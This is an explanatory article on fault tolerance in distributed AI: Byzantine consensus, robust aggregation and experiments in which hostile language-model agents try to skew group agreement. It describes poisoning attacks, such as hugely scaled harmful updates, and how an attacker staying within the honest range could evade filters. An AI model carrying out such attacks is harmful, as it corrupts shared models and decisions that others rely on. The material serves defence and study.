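# Resilience of distributed AI nodes to adversarial threats: robustness, reliability and trust as joint requirements

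## What distributed AI nodes are and why they need four properties at once

A distributed AI system is a group of separate computers or programs that exchange messages to carry out one task, such as training a model, answering queries, controlling equipment or reaching a joint decision. Each participant that computes or decides is a node. Developers split the work when a large model does not fit on one machine, when useful data sit on phones whose owners would rather not upload them, or when a factory controller has to react faster than a distant server can reply. The result then depends on many machines. Some of them will break, and in some networks a hostile party will control a few. Researchers usually write n for the number of nodes and f for the number of faulty ones.

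The four properties that describe how well such a network copes are reliability, robustness, resilience and trust. Laws and technical standards now explicitly require several of them, but the terms overlap in everyday use and in many technical definitions.

### From one owner's data centre to strangers' machines

The largest systems of this kind are training clusters. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma et al., 2026) describes Meta's experience with about 100,000 graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most of the arithmetic in AI. Meta owns every node. Standard training is synchronous. At each step the workers combine their gradients (proposed adjustments to the model's parameters), and none can start the next step until all have finished, so one failed GPU stops the whole job. At this scale a failure occurs every 18 minutes and a full restart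 takes up to 10 minutes, which can leave only 8 minutes in 18 (44%) for training.

Federated learning leaves the data where they are and sends the model to them. Phone keyboards were an early use (Sen and Dasgupta, 2026, *Trustworthy Edge AI*). *Trustworthy Distributed AI Systems* (Wei and Liu, 2024) describes one round of training. A central server picks a small share of the participating devices, called clients, and sends each of them the current model. Each client trains the model on its own data and returns only the changes to the parameters. The server combines these changes, typically by averaging them, and the next round begins. Because the server never receives the data behind an update, it cannot directly distinguish a client with unusual data from one that deliberately sends harmful changes.

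Some projects let strangers supply the computers. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) reports a 40-day run in which 330 contributor nodes, mostly consumer GPUs on ordinary internet connections, trained an 8.6-billion-parameter language model called Pluralis-8B. Nodes joined 669 times and left 607 times during the run. A program called the Authorizer checked each new node's software before admitting the node. Contributors could host only the middle layers of the model, while Pluralis Research, the company behind the project, ran the first and last stages on stable cloud machines. *Covenant-72B* (2026) describes a larger open run, in which peers who could join and leave freely trained a 72-billion-parameter model on about 1.1 trillion tokens (word fragments) of text.

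Edge devices, such as cameras, vehicles, wearable monitors and industrial sensors, run AI close to where data is produced. Sen and Dasgupta give the example of controllers in a smart electricity grid, which shift load and decide which models to run first as demand changes, to keep supply stable through peaks and partial outages. Edge devices are often installed where anyone can open them. Many have too little memory or battery for heavy cryptography, and their built-in software may go without security patches for long periods.

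In newer mobile networks, AI also runs the network itself. Farooq and Zhu (2026), in *Cyber Resilience in Next-Generation Networks*, describe the RAN Intelligent Controller, a platform that hosts small programs for allocating radio spectrum, handing phones over between cells and limiting interference. A weakness in one of these programs could spread bad policies across the whole radio network. Farooq and Zhu also cover designs in which a language model helps manage network slices, the separate virtual networks that an operator runs on shared equipment. A program that uses a language model to choose and carry out actions is called a language-model agent. Its messages are often ordinary text, so an incorrect message can be as fluent as a correct one.

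### How nodes fail

The mildest fault is a crash. The node stops responding, the other nodes detect this, and software or an engineer replaces it. Crashes are frequent but well understood. In a Meta training job on about 32,000 GPUs, hardware caused 78% of the unexpected interruptions. Faulty GPU memory was the largest single cause, and automation handled many of the interruptions.

Delay is harder to deal with because a slow node still works. Engineers call this a gray failure, in which a part functions but runs well below its normal speed. *MCCL* (2026), a paper on communication software for training clusters, cites evidence that slowdowns from network congestion last 72 minutes on average, and that hardware faults can last much longer. In synchronous training, every other worker waits for the slow one, through thousands of steps. Delay is also hard to distinguish from a crash, because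 a node that hasn't answered may still do so.

A wrong result that arrives on time with no warning is worse still. When hardware is the cause, engineers call this silent data corruption. *TrainSDC* (2026) cites an estimate by the team behind Google's Gemini models that such events could affect training every one to two weeks. At Meta, similar numerical faults caused 37 interruptions, 5.5% of the total in the 32,000-GPU job. Salpekar and colleagues traced all 37 to seven machines, after investigations that took from several hours to several days. In one case, the values of 32 neighbouring parameters, out of two trillion, had jumped by more than ten million.

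A jump of that size is at least visible. *TrainSDC* points out that the largest immediate error is not always the most harmful, because some errors fade as training continues while others bias later updates and cause lasting damage. Quiet faults are not rare, either. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) reports that ByteRobust, a system that keeps training jobs running at ByteDance, detected 38,236 explicit failures and 5,948 implicit ones in three months on 9,600 GPUs. The implicit failures, in which performance degraded without any explicit fault signal, were about 13% of the total, though not all of them involved wrong numbers.

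The most severe category is Byzantine behaviour, in which a faulty node may do anything, including send false messages, adapt its behaviour, and send different messages to different nodes. Suppose nine controllers vote on whether to disconnect an overloaded power line. Four vote yes and four vote no. The ninth sends "yes" to the four that voted yes and "no" to the four that voted no. The first group counts five votes to four for disconnecting and acts on that result, while the second counts five to four against. The eight honest nodes have all followed the rules but are now in two incompatible states.

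A Byzantine failure does not require malice. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, has been the standard vocabulary of dependability engineering since 2004. It uses "Byzantine" for any failure that different users perceive differently, which would include a bad voltage that two receivers read differently. Work on distributed AI mostly uses the word more broadly, to mean arbitrary behaviour.

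Avižienis and colleagues warn against automatically assuming the worst everywhere, even though a design that withstands Byzantine nodes can also handle milder faults. A pessimistic assumption covers more of what may happen, but it requires more spare nodes and more complicated mechanisms, and the added complexity can make the system less dependable overall.

### Why an attacker is not just bad luck

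Most reliability arithmetic assumes that faults occur at random and independently. If three servers are each down 1% of the time and their faults are independent, all three are down together one millionth of the time. If they also share a software bug that takes all of them down 0.1% of the time, they are down together for about a thousand times as long, and adding a fourth server with the same bug would not reduce that time. Avižienis and colleagues call such events common-mode failures. Their remedy for design flaws is diversity, meaning copies that do the same job but are designed separately.

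Even accidental failures don't always fit the assumption. Some of the storage drives in Meta's cluster failed because of a single fatal firmware bug, and the seven machines behind the 37 numerical interruptions were clearly not a random sample of the fleet. The assumption no longer holds under attack. Someone who has found a way into one node can try it on every node that runs the same software, so f can go from zero to n in an afternoon.

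The attacker also chooses where to strike. Bennis (2025), in *Resilient-Native & Intelligent NextG Systems*, points out that many real networks have a few hubs that carry most of the connections. These networks survive random failures well, but losing a hub can bring them down. Random faults seldom hit hubs because there are few of them, whereas an attacker looks for them first. Attackers also respond to defences. Farooq and Zhu imagine a flood of traffic aimed at the edge server that helps guide a self-driving car. A firewall with a fixed list of bad addresses does little if the attack keeps changing its apparent source.

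All this makes it hard to estimate the probability of an attack. Engineers can predict disk failures from past rates, but Avižienis and colleagues found no accepted basis in probability theory for evaluating security against intentional faults. Designers therefore tend to guarantee that the output will be correct as long as at most f of the n nodes are faulty. This guarantee is stronger than a probability in that it covers anything the faulty nodes might do, but weaker in that it assumes, without proof, that an attacker can compromise no more than f nodes.

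### Four words and several ways of drawing the lines

Reliability is the probability of correct service over a stated time under stated conditions. Availability, a related measure, is the share of time the service is ready. Robustness means that the network's output stays close to correct while a bounded number of nodes or inputs are wrong or hostile. Resilience is the ability to limit the loss from a disturbance and recover from it, even if the network's designers did not foresee it. Trust is a node's decision to rely on another node for a given task, based on the evidence it has.

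Other authors cut the same ground differently.

| Term | Dependability engineering, 2004 (Avižienis and colleagues) | Recent work on edge AI and networks |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Continuity of correct service | Keeping the probability of failure low (Sen and Dasgupta); taming rare, extreme events (Bennis) |
| Robustness | Dependability in the face of faults from outside the system | Withstanding known uncertainties (Bennis) |
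| Resilience | A synonym for fault tolerance | Absorbing, recovering from and adapting to both accidents and attacks (Sen and Dasgupta) |
| Trust | Accepted dependence | A system-wide property that comes from security, privacy and resilience together (Sen and Dasgupta) |

The definitions differ most on resilience. In the 2004 vocabulary it means no more than fault tolerance, which is the avoidance of service failures when faults are present. Newer authors want the term to cover what happens when the planned defences are no longer enough. Bennis notes that a network may be robust against the loss of N nodes and still fail when it loses more, and that preparing for every combination of failures becomes impractical as networks grow. In Farooq and Zhu's factory example, a routine firmware update slows down a robot controller. A fault-tolerant system may roll back the update if it has a good snapshot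 and detects the error quickly. A resilient system would detect the delay, throttle less urgent work such as periodic sensor uploads, give the freed computing power to the robot and schedule a proper repair for a quiet shift.

AI researchers use "resilience" even more loosely. In *Resilience and Resilient Systems of Artificial Intelligence*, Moskalenko, Kharchenko and colleagues (2023) found one study that used it to mean robustness to adversarial attacks and another that used it to mean robustness to deliberately injected hardware faults. Few studies measured more than one aspect of resilience. Moskalenko and colleagues favour the four stages in a 2012 report by the US National Academy of Sciences: prepare, absorb, recover and adapt. This broader meaning is more useful for networks under attack because it covers the period after a defence has failed. However, claims of resilience are harder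 to check than claims of robustness, because nobody can write a test for an unforeseen disturbance.

The older definition of trust is more precise. Avižienis and colleagues treat trust as a relation between two systems, A and B, and roughly measure A's trust in B by the extent to which A lacks means of tolerating B's failures. Such trust may be unthinking, or unwilling if A has no alternative. By this definition, a training cluster that adds up whatever its workers send trusts every worker completely, whether or not anyone decided that it should. The definition also ties trust to robustness, since a network has less need to trust a node whose errors it can tolerate.

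All four properties apply to the network as well as to its parts. Bennis observes that resilient components do not guarantee a resilient system, and that a system can be resilient even when its components are not.

### Ten nodes and one number

A small example shows how the properties depend on one another. Ten nodes each estimate a quantity whose true value is 10, and a coordinator combines their answers. Each node is up 99% of the time, independently of the others.

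If the coordinator waits for all ten nodes, each available 99% of the time, the probability of getting an answer is 0.99 to the tenth power, or 90.4%. The service is then unavailable for about 35 days a year. Accepting any seven replies solves this problem for crashes, because the service stops only when four or more nodes are down together. The chance of that is about two in a million, or roughly one minute a year.

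Now one node reports 1,000 while the other nine report 10. The mean of the ten values is 109. Every node is up and has replied on time, so an availability monitor would show no problem. The coordinator can switch from the mean to the median, the middle value when the reports are sorted (for ten reports, the point halfway between the fifth and the sixth). The median is still 10, and it would be 10 even if the faulty node reported a million. It stays at 10 with up to four false reports, but five false reports of 1,000 move it to 505, and six move it to 1,000.

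Here, the remedy for crashes weakens the remedy for false answers. Four hostile nodes out of ten cannot shift the median. But if the coordinator acts on the first seven replies, all four may be among them, since a node that makes up its answer can reply at once. Four out of seven is a majority, so the output is 1,000. Proceeding without three nodes reduces the number of hostile nodes the coordinator can tolerate from four to three.

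The discussion so far has assumed that each identity belongs to a separate node. The median gives each identity one vote, and in an open network, creating an identity may take no more than opening an account. If one person registers eleven false identities alongside the ten honest nodes, there are 21 reports, and the median is the eleventh in order, which is a false report of 1,000. The output is wrong even though no honest node has failed and the median was computed correctly. This is a Sybil attack, and no rule that only counts votes can stop it. The network needs a basis for deciding which identities to admit and how much to rely on them.

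Suppose admission is sound, the median is in place and all ten nodes start out honest. An attacker takes over each node after 300 days on average, independently of the others, and nobody repairs anything. The attacker takes over the fifth node after about 194 days on average, and from then on the output is wrong. A higher threshold would only delay this. If repair takes a week on average, the attacker controls a given node about 2.3% of the time (7 days in every 307) and is very unlikely to control five at once. This still assumes that the takeovers are independent. If every repaired node comes back with the vulnerability that let the attacker in, repairing nodes within a week helps little.

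The median even makes repair less likely, because the output stays at 10 while one, two, three and then four nodes fall, so nobody has a reason to look. Avižienis and colleagues warn more generally that masking faults can conceal a gradual and eventually fatal loss of spare capacity, which is why practical systems pair masking with error detection. The coordinator should therefore record which nodes disagree with the median, even when the disagreement is harmless.

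Repair is not enough on its own either. In the design that Salpekar and colleagues built at Meta, recovering GPUs can fetch the current state of the model directly from other GPUs. This is quick, and it is safe as long as the copies are good. In a network where the copies may be false, a node that recovers this way may pick up the corruption it was supposed to escape. Careful admission does not prevent every fault. Meta chose, bought and housed every machine in its cluster, and seven of them still produced numerical faults that took up to several days to trace.

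Not every network needs all four properties at full strength. Avižienis and colleagues note that a given system may not need every attribute of dependability, and a company that owns its machines can reasonably put less effort into keeping out impostors and more into detecting faulty chips. Pluralis, by contrast, could not remove a faulty card from a contributor's home. Its software dropped nodes that missed their deadlines during averaging, and the run continued through about 600 departures. But it reconciled copies of the model with a weighted mean, which a single false report can shift, so it relied heavily on the Authorizer's check of each newcomer's software.

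## Reaching agreement when some nodes lie

In the ten-node example, every node reported to one coordinator, and the only difficulty was how to combine the reports. Many networks have no node that all the others can rely on, so the nodes have to compare values among themselves, and a faulty node can send a different value to each of them. Honest nodes can then have different lists of reports and get different answers, even if they all use a good rule such as the median.

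Pease, Shostak and Lamport (1980), in *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults*, set out what a solution has to achieve. Each node holds a private value, such as a clock time or a sensor reading, and after exchanging messages each honest node writes down a list of all n values. Every honest node must end up with the same list, and the entry for each honest node must be the value that node held. The entry for a faulty node can be anything, as long as all the honest nodes have the same one. The honest nodes can then apply the median, or any other fixed rule, to the list and get the same result without working out which nodes are faulty.

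Two years later, the same researchers gave the problem its usual name in *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982). In the paper, a commander sends an order to several lieutenants, and any of these generals, including the commander, may be a traitor. All loyal lieutenants must obey the same order, and if the commander is loyal, it must be the order he sent. Running a protocol that achieves this once with each node as the commander produces the whole list.

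Nodes can agree on a value that is wrong. Lamport and colleagues point out that if one broken sensor supplies the input, a protocol can guarantee only that every node uses the same bad reading.

### Three nodes are too few

Suppose there are three controllers, A, B and C, and one may be faulty. A sends B and C an order about an overloaded power line, and B and C then report to each other what they received.

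Suppose A is honest and orders B and C to disconnect the line, but C is faulty and tells B that the order was to keep it connected. B must disconnect the line, because honest controllers must follow an honest sender's order. Now suppose A is faulty and orders B to disconnect the line but C to keep it connected, and C honestly reports its order to B. B receives the same messages in both cases, so it must disconnect the line here too. By the same reasoning, C must follow the order it received directly and keep the line connected, so the two honest controllers do opposite things.

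Pease and colleagues proved that no procedure works for three nodes, even if they can exchange messages forever. The formal proof matters because Lamport and colleagues had seen equally plausible informal arguments for false results and advised readers to be very suspicious of such reasoning.

The result extends to larger networks. Suppose a protocol let six nodes tolerate two faulty ones. Three controllers could each simulate two of the six nodes, and a single faulty controller would then account for only two faulty nodes. The protocol would bring the two honest controllers to agreement, which is impossible. The same argument rules out any protocol that tolerates f faults with 3f or fewer nodes, so n must be at least 3f + 1, which means four nodes for one fault, seven for two and ten for three. An honest majority is therefore not enough. Lamport and colleagues showed that the same bound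 holds for approximate agreement, where the lieutenants only have to attack within ten minutes of one another.

### Four nodes and quorums of three

With a fourth controller, D, the problem has a simple solution. A sends its order to B, C and D, and each of them passes what it received on to the other two. Each now has three reports of A's order and takes the majority.

If A is honest and D is faulty, B receives the true order from both A and C, so the majority is correct whatever D sends. If A is faulty, then B, C and D are honest and relay what they received, so all three hold the same three reports. If A sent "disconnect" to two of them and "keep connected" to the third, all three will disconnect. If there is no majority, they all use the same default.

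The general version for f faults takes f + 1 rounds. After the first round, nodes relay what they received in the previous round, so the number of messages grows very fast. With ten nodes and three faults, the last round alone takes 9 × 8 × 7 × 6 = 3,024 messages to distribute one node's value. Dolev and Strong's *Polynomial Algorithms for Multiple Processor Agreement* gives protocols whose message count grows far more slowly, and proves that no protocol can guarantee agreement in fewer than f + 1 rounds.

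Practical systems mostly use quorums, meaning that a minimum number of nodes must respond before the network acts. Since f nodes may be silent, the network must be able to proceed with n − f replies, which is three replies when at most one of four nodes is faulty. Any two groups of three from these four nodes share at least two nodes. At least one of the shared nodes is therefore honest and will not confirm two conflicting decisions, so those decisions cannot both collect three confirmations. This protection fails with three nodes and quorums of two, because A and B can form one quorum, B and C can form another, and the only node they share, B, may be the liar.

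*Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance and Proactive Recovery* (Castro and Liskov, 2002) gives the argument in general form. Two quorums of n − f nodes overlap in at least n − 2f nodes. Up to f of those may be faulty, which leaves at least n − 3f honest ones, so guaranteeing one honest node in the overlap requires n to be greater than 3f. With ten nodes, at most three of them faulty, a quorum is seven and any two quorums share at least four nodes, so at least one shared node is honest. The same limit of three applied to the coordinator that acted on the first seven of ten replies.

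Their earlier paper, *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance* (1999), describes a working system built on this idea. Copies of a service, called replicas, run on separate nodes. One replica, the primary, gives each incoming request a sequence number and sends it to the rest. The replicas tell one another which request they received under that number, and a replica that has a quorum of matching announcements broadcasts a commit message. Each replica carries out the request once it has a quorum of commits. The announcements stop a lying primary from giving two requests the same number, and the commits preserve the decision if the other replicas replace the primary. The client accepts an answer when f + 1 replicas have returned it, since at least one of them must be honest.

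All this added little overhead. Castro and Liskov built a file service this way and found it only 3% slower than a standard one with no replication. In the 2002 tests, with four and seven replicas, the service ranged from 2% faster to 24% slower than production file systems.

Two of the conditions are hard for AI nodes to meet. The replicas must be deterministic, so that the same requests in the same order always produce the same results. A language model that picks its words partly at random does not meet this condition, so two honest copies may give different answers. Replicas must also fail more or less independently, and Castro and Liskov see little benefit in replication when they do not. If a model has a blind spot, four copies of it would all give the same wrong answer.

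### What signatures and clocks change

The three-controller argument depends on C being able to misreport A's order. Digital signatures prevent this, because only the sender can produce its signature and anyone can check it. C can still withhold a signed order, but it cannot alter one. If A signs two contradictory orders, B and C exchange them, which gives both nodes proof that A is faulty, and both apply the same fallback rule. Lamport and colleagues proved that, with signatures, the honest nodes can agree however many of the others are faulty. An honest majority may still be necessary after agreement. For example, if the nodes put the agreed values to a majority vote, six lying nodes out of ten will decide the result.

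The protocols of Lamport and colleagues, with or without signatures, assume a synchronous network, in which messages arrive within a known time and the nodes' clocks roughly match, so that a node can tell when a message is not coming. The internet does not guarantee this. If A is faulty and messages between B and C are slow, A can send B a signed order to disconnect and C a signed order to keep the line connected. B hears nothing from C and cannot tell whether C has crashed. A protocol that tolerates one crashed node must eventually let B act on A's order alone, and must let C do the same. B and C can therefore act on conflicting orders before either sees the order the other received.

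*Consensus in the Presence of Partial Synchrony* (Dwork, Lynch and Stockmeyer, 1988) gives the number of nodes needed to reach agreement under different timing assumptions. Its middle case, partial synchrony, covers networks where a limit on message delay exists but nobody knows it, and networks where a known limit holds only after some unknown time. The table lists the smallest number of nodes, n, that can tolerate f faulty nodes.

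| Type of fault | Known limit on delay | Partial synchrony | No limit on delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash | No minimum beyond f | 2f + 1 | Impossible |
| Byzantine, with signatures | No minimum beyond f | 3f + 1 | Impossible |
| Byzantine, without signatures | 3f + 1 | 3f + 1 | Impossible |

Under partial synchrony, signatures do not raise the number of lying nodes that a network can tolerate, but they have other uses, such as stopping one node from impersonating another.

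The last column rests on a result usually called FLP, after Fischer, Lynch and Paterson. *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process* (1985) proves that in a network with no limit on message delay, no shared clock and no way to tell a crashed node from a slow one, no deterministic protocol can guarantee a decision if even one node may crash. This holds even when no node lies and every message eventually arrives.

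The proof concerns undecided states of the network, from which both "yes" and "no" are still possible outcomes. At least one starting state must be undecided. Otherwise there would be two starting states that differ in a single node's input, one bound to end in "yes" and the other in "no". If that node crashed at the start, the remaining nodes could not tell the two states apart and would have to decide the same way in both, which is a contradiction. Fischer and colleagues then show that from any undecided state, the oldest waiting message can always be delivered, perhaps after some others, in a way that leaves the network undecided. An unlucky order of deliveries can therefore keep the network undecided forever. No node crashes in that endless run, but the possibility of a crash is enough to prevent agreement because it stops the nodes from waiting for everyone.

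This result concerns liveness, the guarantee that the network eventually decides something. It does not rule out protocols that are always safe, meaning that they never decide anything wrong, or protocols that use chance. In *Byzantine Generals*, Michael Rabin gave a randomised protocol that works without timing assumptions and finishes in a small expected number of rounds, however many nodes there are. Fischer and colleagues wrote that their result did not mean agreement problems were unsolvable in practice.

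Castro and Liskov's protocol needs a timing assumption only for liveness, not for safety. If an attacker floods the network, clients may get no reply until the flood ends, but they never get a wrong one. Two earlier systems, Rampart and SecureRing, relied on timing for correctness as well. An attacker could slow down honest nodes until the others marked them as faulty and expelled them, and slowing a node is usually easier than breaking into it. A file server can wait out an attack, but a controller dealing with an overloaded power line may not be able to.

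### When not every node can reach every other

Roadside sensors and drones often communicate only with nearby nodes, so messages pass through other nodes, some of them faulty. Agreement then depends on the network's connectivity, the smallest number of nodes whose removal would split it. Dolev (1982), in *The Byzantine generals strike again*, proved that agreement without signatures is possible if and only if f is less than a third of the nodes and the connectivity is more than 2f.

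An earlier paper by Dolev, *Unanimity in an Unknown and Unreliable Environment* (1981), explains where the 2f comes from. If the connectivity is at least 2f + 1, there are at least 2f + 1 routes between any two nodes that share no intermediate node. The sender transmits a copy of its message along each route. Each faulty node is on at most one route, so faulty nodes can corrupt at most f copies, and at least f + 1 correct copies arrive. The receiver accepts a value that arrives by f + 1 separate routes. With only 2f routes, it could receive f copies of one value and f of another and have no way to choose. Signatures relax this condition too. Lamport and colleagues found that on a synchronous network with signed messages, the honest nodes only need to be able to reach one another through honest nodes.

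Sending copies along separate routes takes substantial resources, and in many versions each node needs a lot of information about the layout of the whole network. These demands are hard for a cheap sensor to meet in a network whose links keep changing.

### A filter that uses only neighbours' values

Controllers that need a common temperature estimate or heading can work with values that gradually converge. LeBlanc, Zhang and colleagues (2013), in *Resilient Asymptotic Consensus in Robust Networks*, trace a simple method for this back to work on fully connected networks. In each round, a node collects its neighbours' values, discards the f highest and the f lowest, and moves to an average of values that remain. Such methods are called Mean-Subsequence-Reduced (MSR) algorithms.

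The weighted version, W-MSR, discards fewer values. *Resilient Average Consensus* (2022) explains that a node discards a high value only if it is above the node's own, and a low value only if it is below. The node removes up to f values on each side and averages the rest with its own.

In a fully connected network of five nodes with f = 1, the honest nodes A, B, C and D hold 10, 12, 14 and 22. The fifth node is Byzantine and sends 1,000 to A and B but 0 to C and D. One round of W-MSR with equal weights goes as follows.

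| Node | Own value | Received | Discarded | New value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 12, 14, 22, 1,000 | 1,000 | 14.5 |
| B | 12 | 10, 14, 22, 1,000 | 10 and 1,000 | 16 |
| C | 14 | 10, 12, 22, 0 | 0 and 22 | 12 |
| D | 22 | 10, 12, 14, 0 | 0 | 14.5 |

The gap between the highest and lowest honest values has shrunk from 12 to 4. If the nodes had averaged all the values, A and B would now hold 211.6, while C and D would hold 11.6. Plain MSR would also have made A discard 12, the lowest value it received, although 12 is above A's own value and came from an honest node.

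The filter removes any false value outside the range of the honest values. If a liar's high number survives, at least one of the f higher numbers that A removed must have come from an honest node. The honest nodes' values therefore always stay between their lowest and highest starting values, here 10 and 22. A liar can still pull the result upwards by reporting 21 every round, so nodes that need the exact average of the honest values cannot rely on this method.

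High connectivity is not enough either. A network might have two groups of 50 nodes, with each node linked to all the others in its group and to one partner in the other group. An attacker would have to remove 50 nodes to split this network. But if every node in one group holds 10, every node in the other holds 20, and f = 1, each node receives only one outside value, discards it as the most extreme, and keeps its own. The groups never agree, even though no node is lying. *Robustness of Complex Networks with Implications for Consensus and Contagion* (2012) uses a network of this kind to show that connectivity is the wrong measure for such filters.

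LeBlanc and colleagues replaced it with a property of the network's layout that they also call robustness. A network is r-robust if, for any two separate groups of nodes, at least one group contains a node with r or more neighbours outside that group, so outside information always reaches one of the two. W-MSR succeeds if the network is (2f + 1)-robust and no honest node has more than f faulty neighbours. Five fully connected nodes meet the robustness condition for f = 1. The network formed by the two groups of 50 is only 1-robust.

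*A Survey of Graph-Theoretic Approaches* (2022) describes this much stronger requirement as the tradeoff for a method that takes little computation. The tradeoff can be worthwhile, because a node needs no map of the network or list of suspect nodes and only has to sort a few numbers each round. However, the designer must check the network's layout in advance and guess f.

### Tests with language-model agents

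The protocols above assume that honest nodes follow fixed rules, but language-model agents follow prompts. Two experiments in 2026 tested whether groups of these agents could agree on a number.

In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) gave each agent a random starting number between 0 and 50. In each round, every agent sent everyone a proposal with a short justification, then voted on whether to stop. A run ended when two-thirds voted to stop, and failed if this hadn't happened after 50 rounds. It counted as valid agreement only if all honest agents held the same number and one of them had started with it. The agents had no reason to prefer any number over another.

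Only 41.6% of 600 games with no attackers ended in valid agreement. The rate was 67.4% for the larger of the two models, Qwen3-14B, and 15.8% for the smaller, Qwen3-8B. Groups of four agreed in 46.6% of games and groups of sixteen in 33.3%. The 14B model's rate was 59.1% when the prompt mentioned that hostile agents might be present and 75.4% when it did not, although all the agents were honest in both cases.

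This is a poor result for an easy task. With no attackers and every message delivered, a program that adopts the lowest number in the first round would succeed every time. The agents had instructions to converge but no common rule for doing so. Most failures were stalls in which time ran out, so the agents lost liveness far more often than safety.

When Berdoz and colleagues added one to four hostile agents to eight honest ones running the 14B model, agreement became rarer still, but the group again seldom settled on an invalid result. The stopping rule probably explains part of this, because with four hostile agents, all eight honest ones had to vote to stop in the same round unless a hostile one joined them. The attackers were also weaker than true Byzantine nodes, since they had to send the same message to everyone, and the study tried only one attack strategy.

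Anand and Pappas (2026), in *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, asked whether the classical filter would help. They used 15 honest agents running Llama-3.2-3B, a small model, and added increasing numbers of hostile agents instructed to pull the group towards high or low numbers. With 15 honest nodes, the 3f + 1 bound allows up to seven hostile ones, but the agents failed below that limit. With six attackers, none of the 30 games, run at three different lengths, ended in agreement.

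They then put ordinary code between the agents to remove the f highest and f lowest proposals before an honest agent saw them. Agreement rose to about 100% and stayed there when the filter was set for six attackers but there were four, two or none. This is useful because a defender rarely knows the exact number. With no attackers, agreement rose from 60% to 100%, so the filter seems to have helped the honest agents converge as well as blocking hostile proposals. These last figures are rough because they come from ten games per setting.

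The filter worked even beyond the theoretical limit because the attack was weak. The limit applies to the worst possible attacker, but these attackers didn't know about the filter and pushed towards the extreme values it removes. Anand and Pappas acknowledge that an attacker who stayed inside the honest range could get past it. On a second network with some links missing, unfiltered agents already agreed most of the time and the filter added little. Anand and Pappas attribute this to the network's dense connections, but the filter made a large difference on the fully connected network, which is denser.

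Both studies used models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading models of late 2026, so their success rates are a poor guide to how stronger agents would perform. The case for leaving agreement to ordinary code does not depend on those rates, because code can follow a protocol exactly while the models supply the proposals. Adding a filter is not enough to preserve the classical guarantee. The theorems also assume a fixed rule for updating after the filter, but in the experiment a language model chose each new number.

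Agents also usually have to agree on something more complex than a number, such as a plan or a piece of code, so they can't discard the highest and lowest values. Model updates in distributed training raise a related problem. Each update is a list of millions or billions of numbers, and it can be harmful as a whole even if no single number stands out.

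## Combining model updates from nodes that may be hostile

A model learns through many small changes to its parameters. At each step, a node computes the model's loss, which measures how wrong its outputs are on some training data. The node also computes the gradient, which lists, for each parameter, how fast the loss would rise if that parameter increased. Moving the parameters a small distance in the direction opposite the gradient lowers the loss.

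In distributed training, a server sends the current model θ to n nodes. Each honest node computes the gradient on its own data and sends it back. The server uses an aggregation rule to combine the n gradients into a single vector R, then updates the model to θ − γR, where the learning rate γ sets the step size. Clients in federated learning usually take several steps on their own and return the total change, but the server has the same problem of combining what they return. This section assumes the server is honest, so the nodes need no agreement protocol. It also assumes each node returns an update for the whole model, unlike in training split by layers, where nodes pass one another intermediate results.

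The usual rule is to take the plain average of the updates. In the ten-node example, a single false report moved that average from 10 to 109. A larger false value moves it further, so one hostile node can shift the model by any amount. In *Back to the Drawing Board*, Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021) multiplied a harmful update by a constant as large as 10²⁰, and a single such update is enough to ruin the model.

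### Four replacements for the average

In this example, seven nodes train a model with two parameters. The five honest nodes send (1, 3), (2, 0), (2, 4), (3, 3) and (4, 2), whose average is (2.4, 2.4). The two hostile nodes both send (20, −10). In the table, x₁ to xₙ are the updates, f is 2, and ‖a − b‖ is the straight-line distance between two updates.

| Rule | Formula | Output | Distance from honest average |
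|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | (x₁ + … + xₙ) / n | (7.4, −1.1) | 6.2 |
| Coordinate-wise median | For each parameter, the middle of the n values | (3, 2) | 0.7 |
| Trimmed mean | For each parameter, drop the f highest and f lowest values, then divide the sum of the rest by n − 2f | (3, 1.7) | 0.9 |
| Geometric median | The point z that minimises ‖z − x₁‖ + … + ‖z − xₙ‖ | (3.5, 2.0) | 1.2 |
| Krum | The update xᵢ with the lowest sum of ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖² over its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours xⱼ | (3, 3) | 0.8 |

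For the first parameter, the sorted values are 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 20 and 20, so the median is 3. Trimming two values from each end leaves 2, 3 and 4, which also average 3. Krum, which Blanchard and colleagues introduced in 2017, scores each update as a whole. The three nearest neighbours of (3, 3) are at squared distances of 2, 2 and 4, which sum to a score of 8. Each hostile update is at distance zero from the other, but its next two neighbours are at squared distances of 400 and 424, so it scores 824.

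If the hostile nodes sent values a thousand times larger, the outputs of the median, the trimmed mean and Krum would not change, and the geometric median would barely move. All these rules compare individual updates, which a server cannot do if clients mask them for privacy.

None of the outputs equals the honest average, and no rule can guarantee one that does. Researchers measure the shortfall with a robustness coefficient, κ (kappa). A rule has coefficient κ if the squared distance between its output and the honest average is never more than κ times the average squared distance of the honest updates from that average. The lowest κ that any rule can have is f/(n − 2f), according to Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*. Here the lowest κ is 2/3 and the honest updates have an average squared distance of 2.88, so even an ideal rule could guarantee only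 an output within about 1.4 of the honest average. The rules in the table came closer than that because the attack was crude.

Some aggregation rules are inaccurate even when no node is hostile. *Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data* (Wang, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) lists proven coefficients for each rule, where lower is better. With a tenth of the nodes hostile, the formulas give 0.84 for the trimmed mean, 5.1 for the coordinate-wise median and 6.75 for Krum, against an ideal of 0.125. As the hostile share falls to zero, the trimmed mean's coefficient also falls to zero, but the median's falls only to 4 and Krum's to 6. Krum keeps one node's update and discards the rest, which reduces accuracy when each node has different data. In a comparison by Shejwalkar and colleagues, with photographs divided unevenly among 1,000 clients,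 plain averaging and the trimmed mean both reached 86.6% accuracy, the median 84.2% and Krum 46.9%. Multi-Krum, which picks several updates in turn and averages them, reached 86.2%.

### Bringing honest updates closer together

The error depends on how far apart the honest updates are, so reducing that spread before applying a rule helps. Part of the spread is noise, because nodes usually compute each gradient on a small random batch of their data. Even two nodes with identical data therefore send different gradients.

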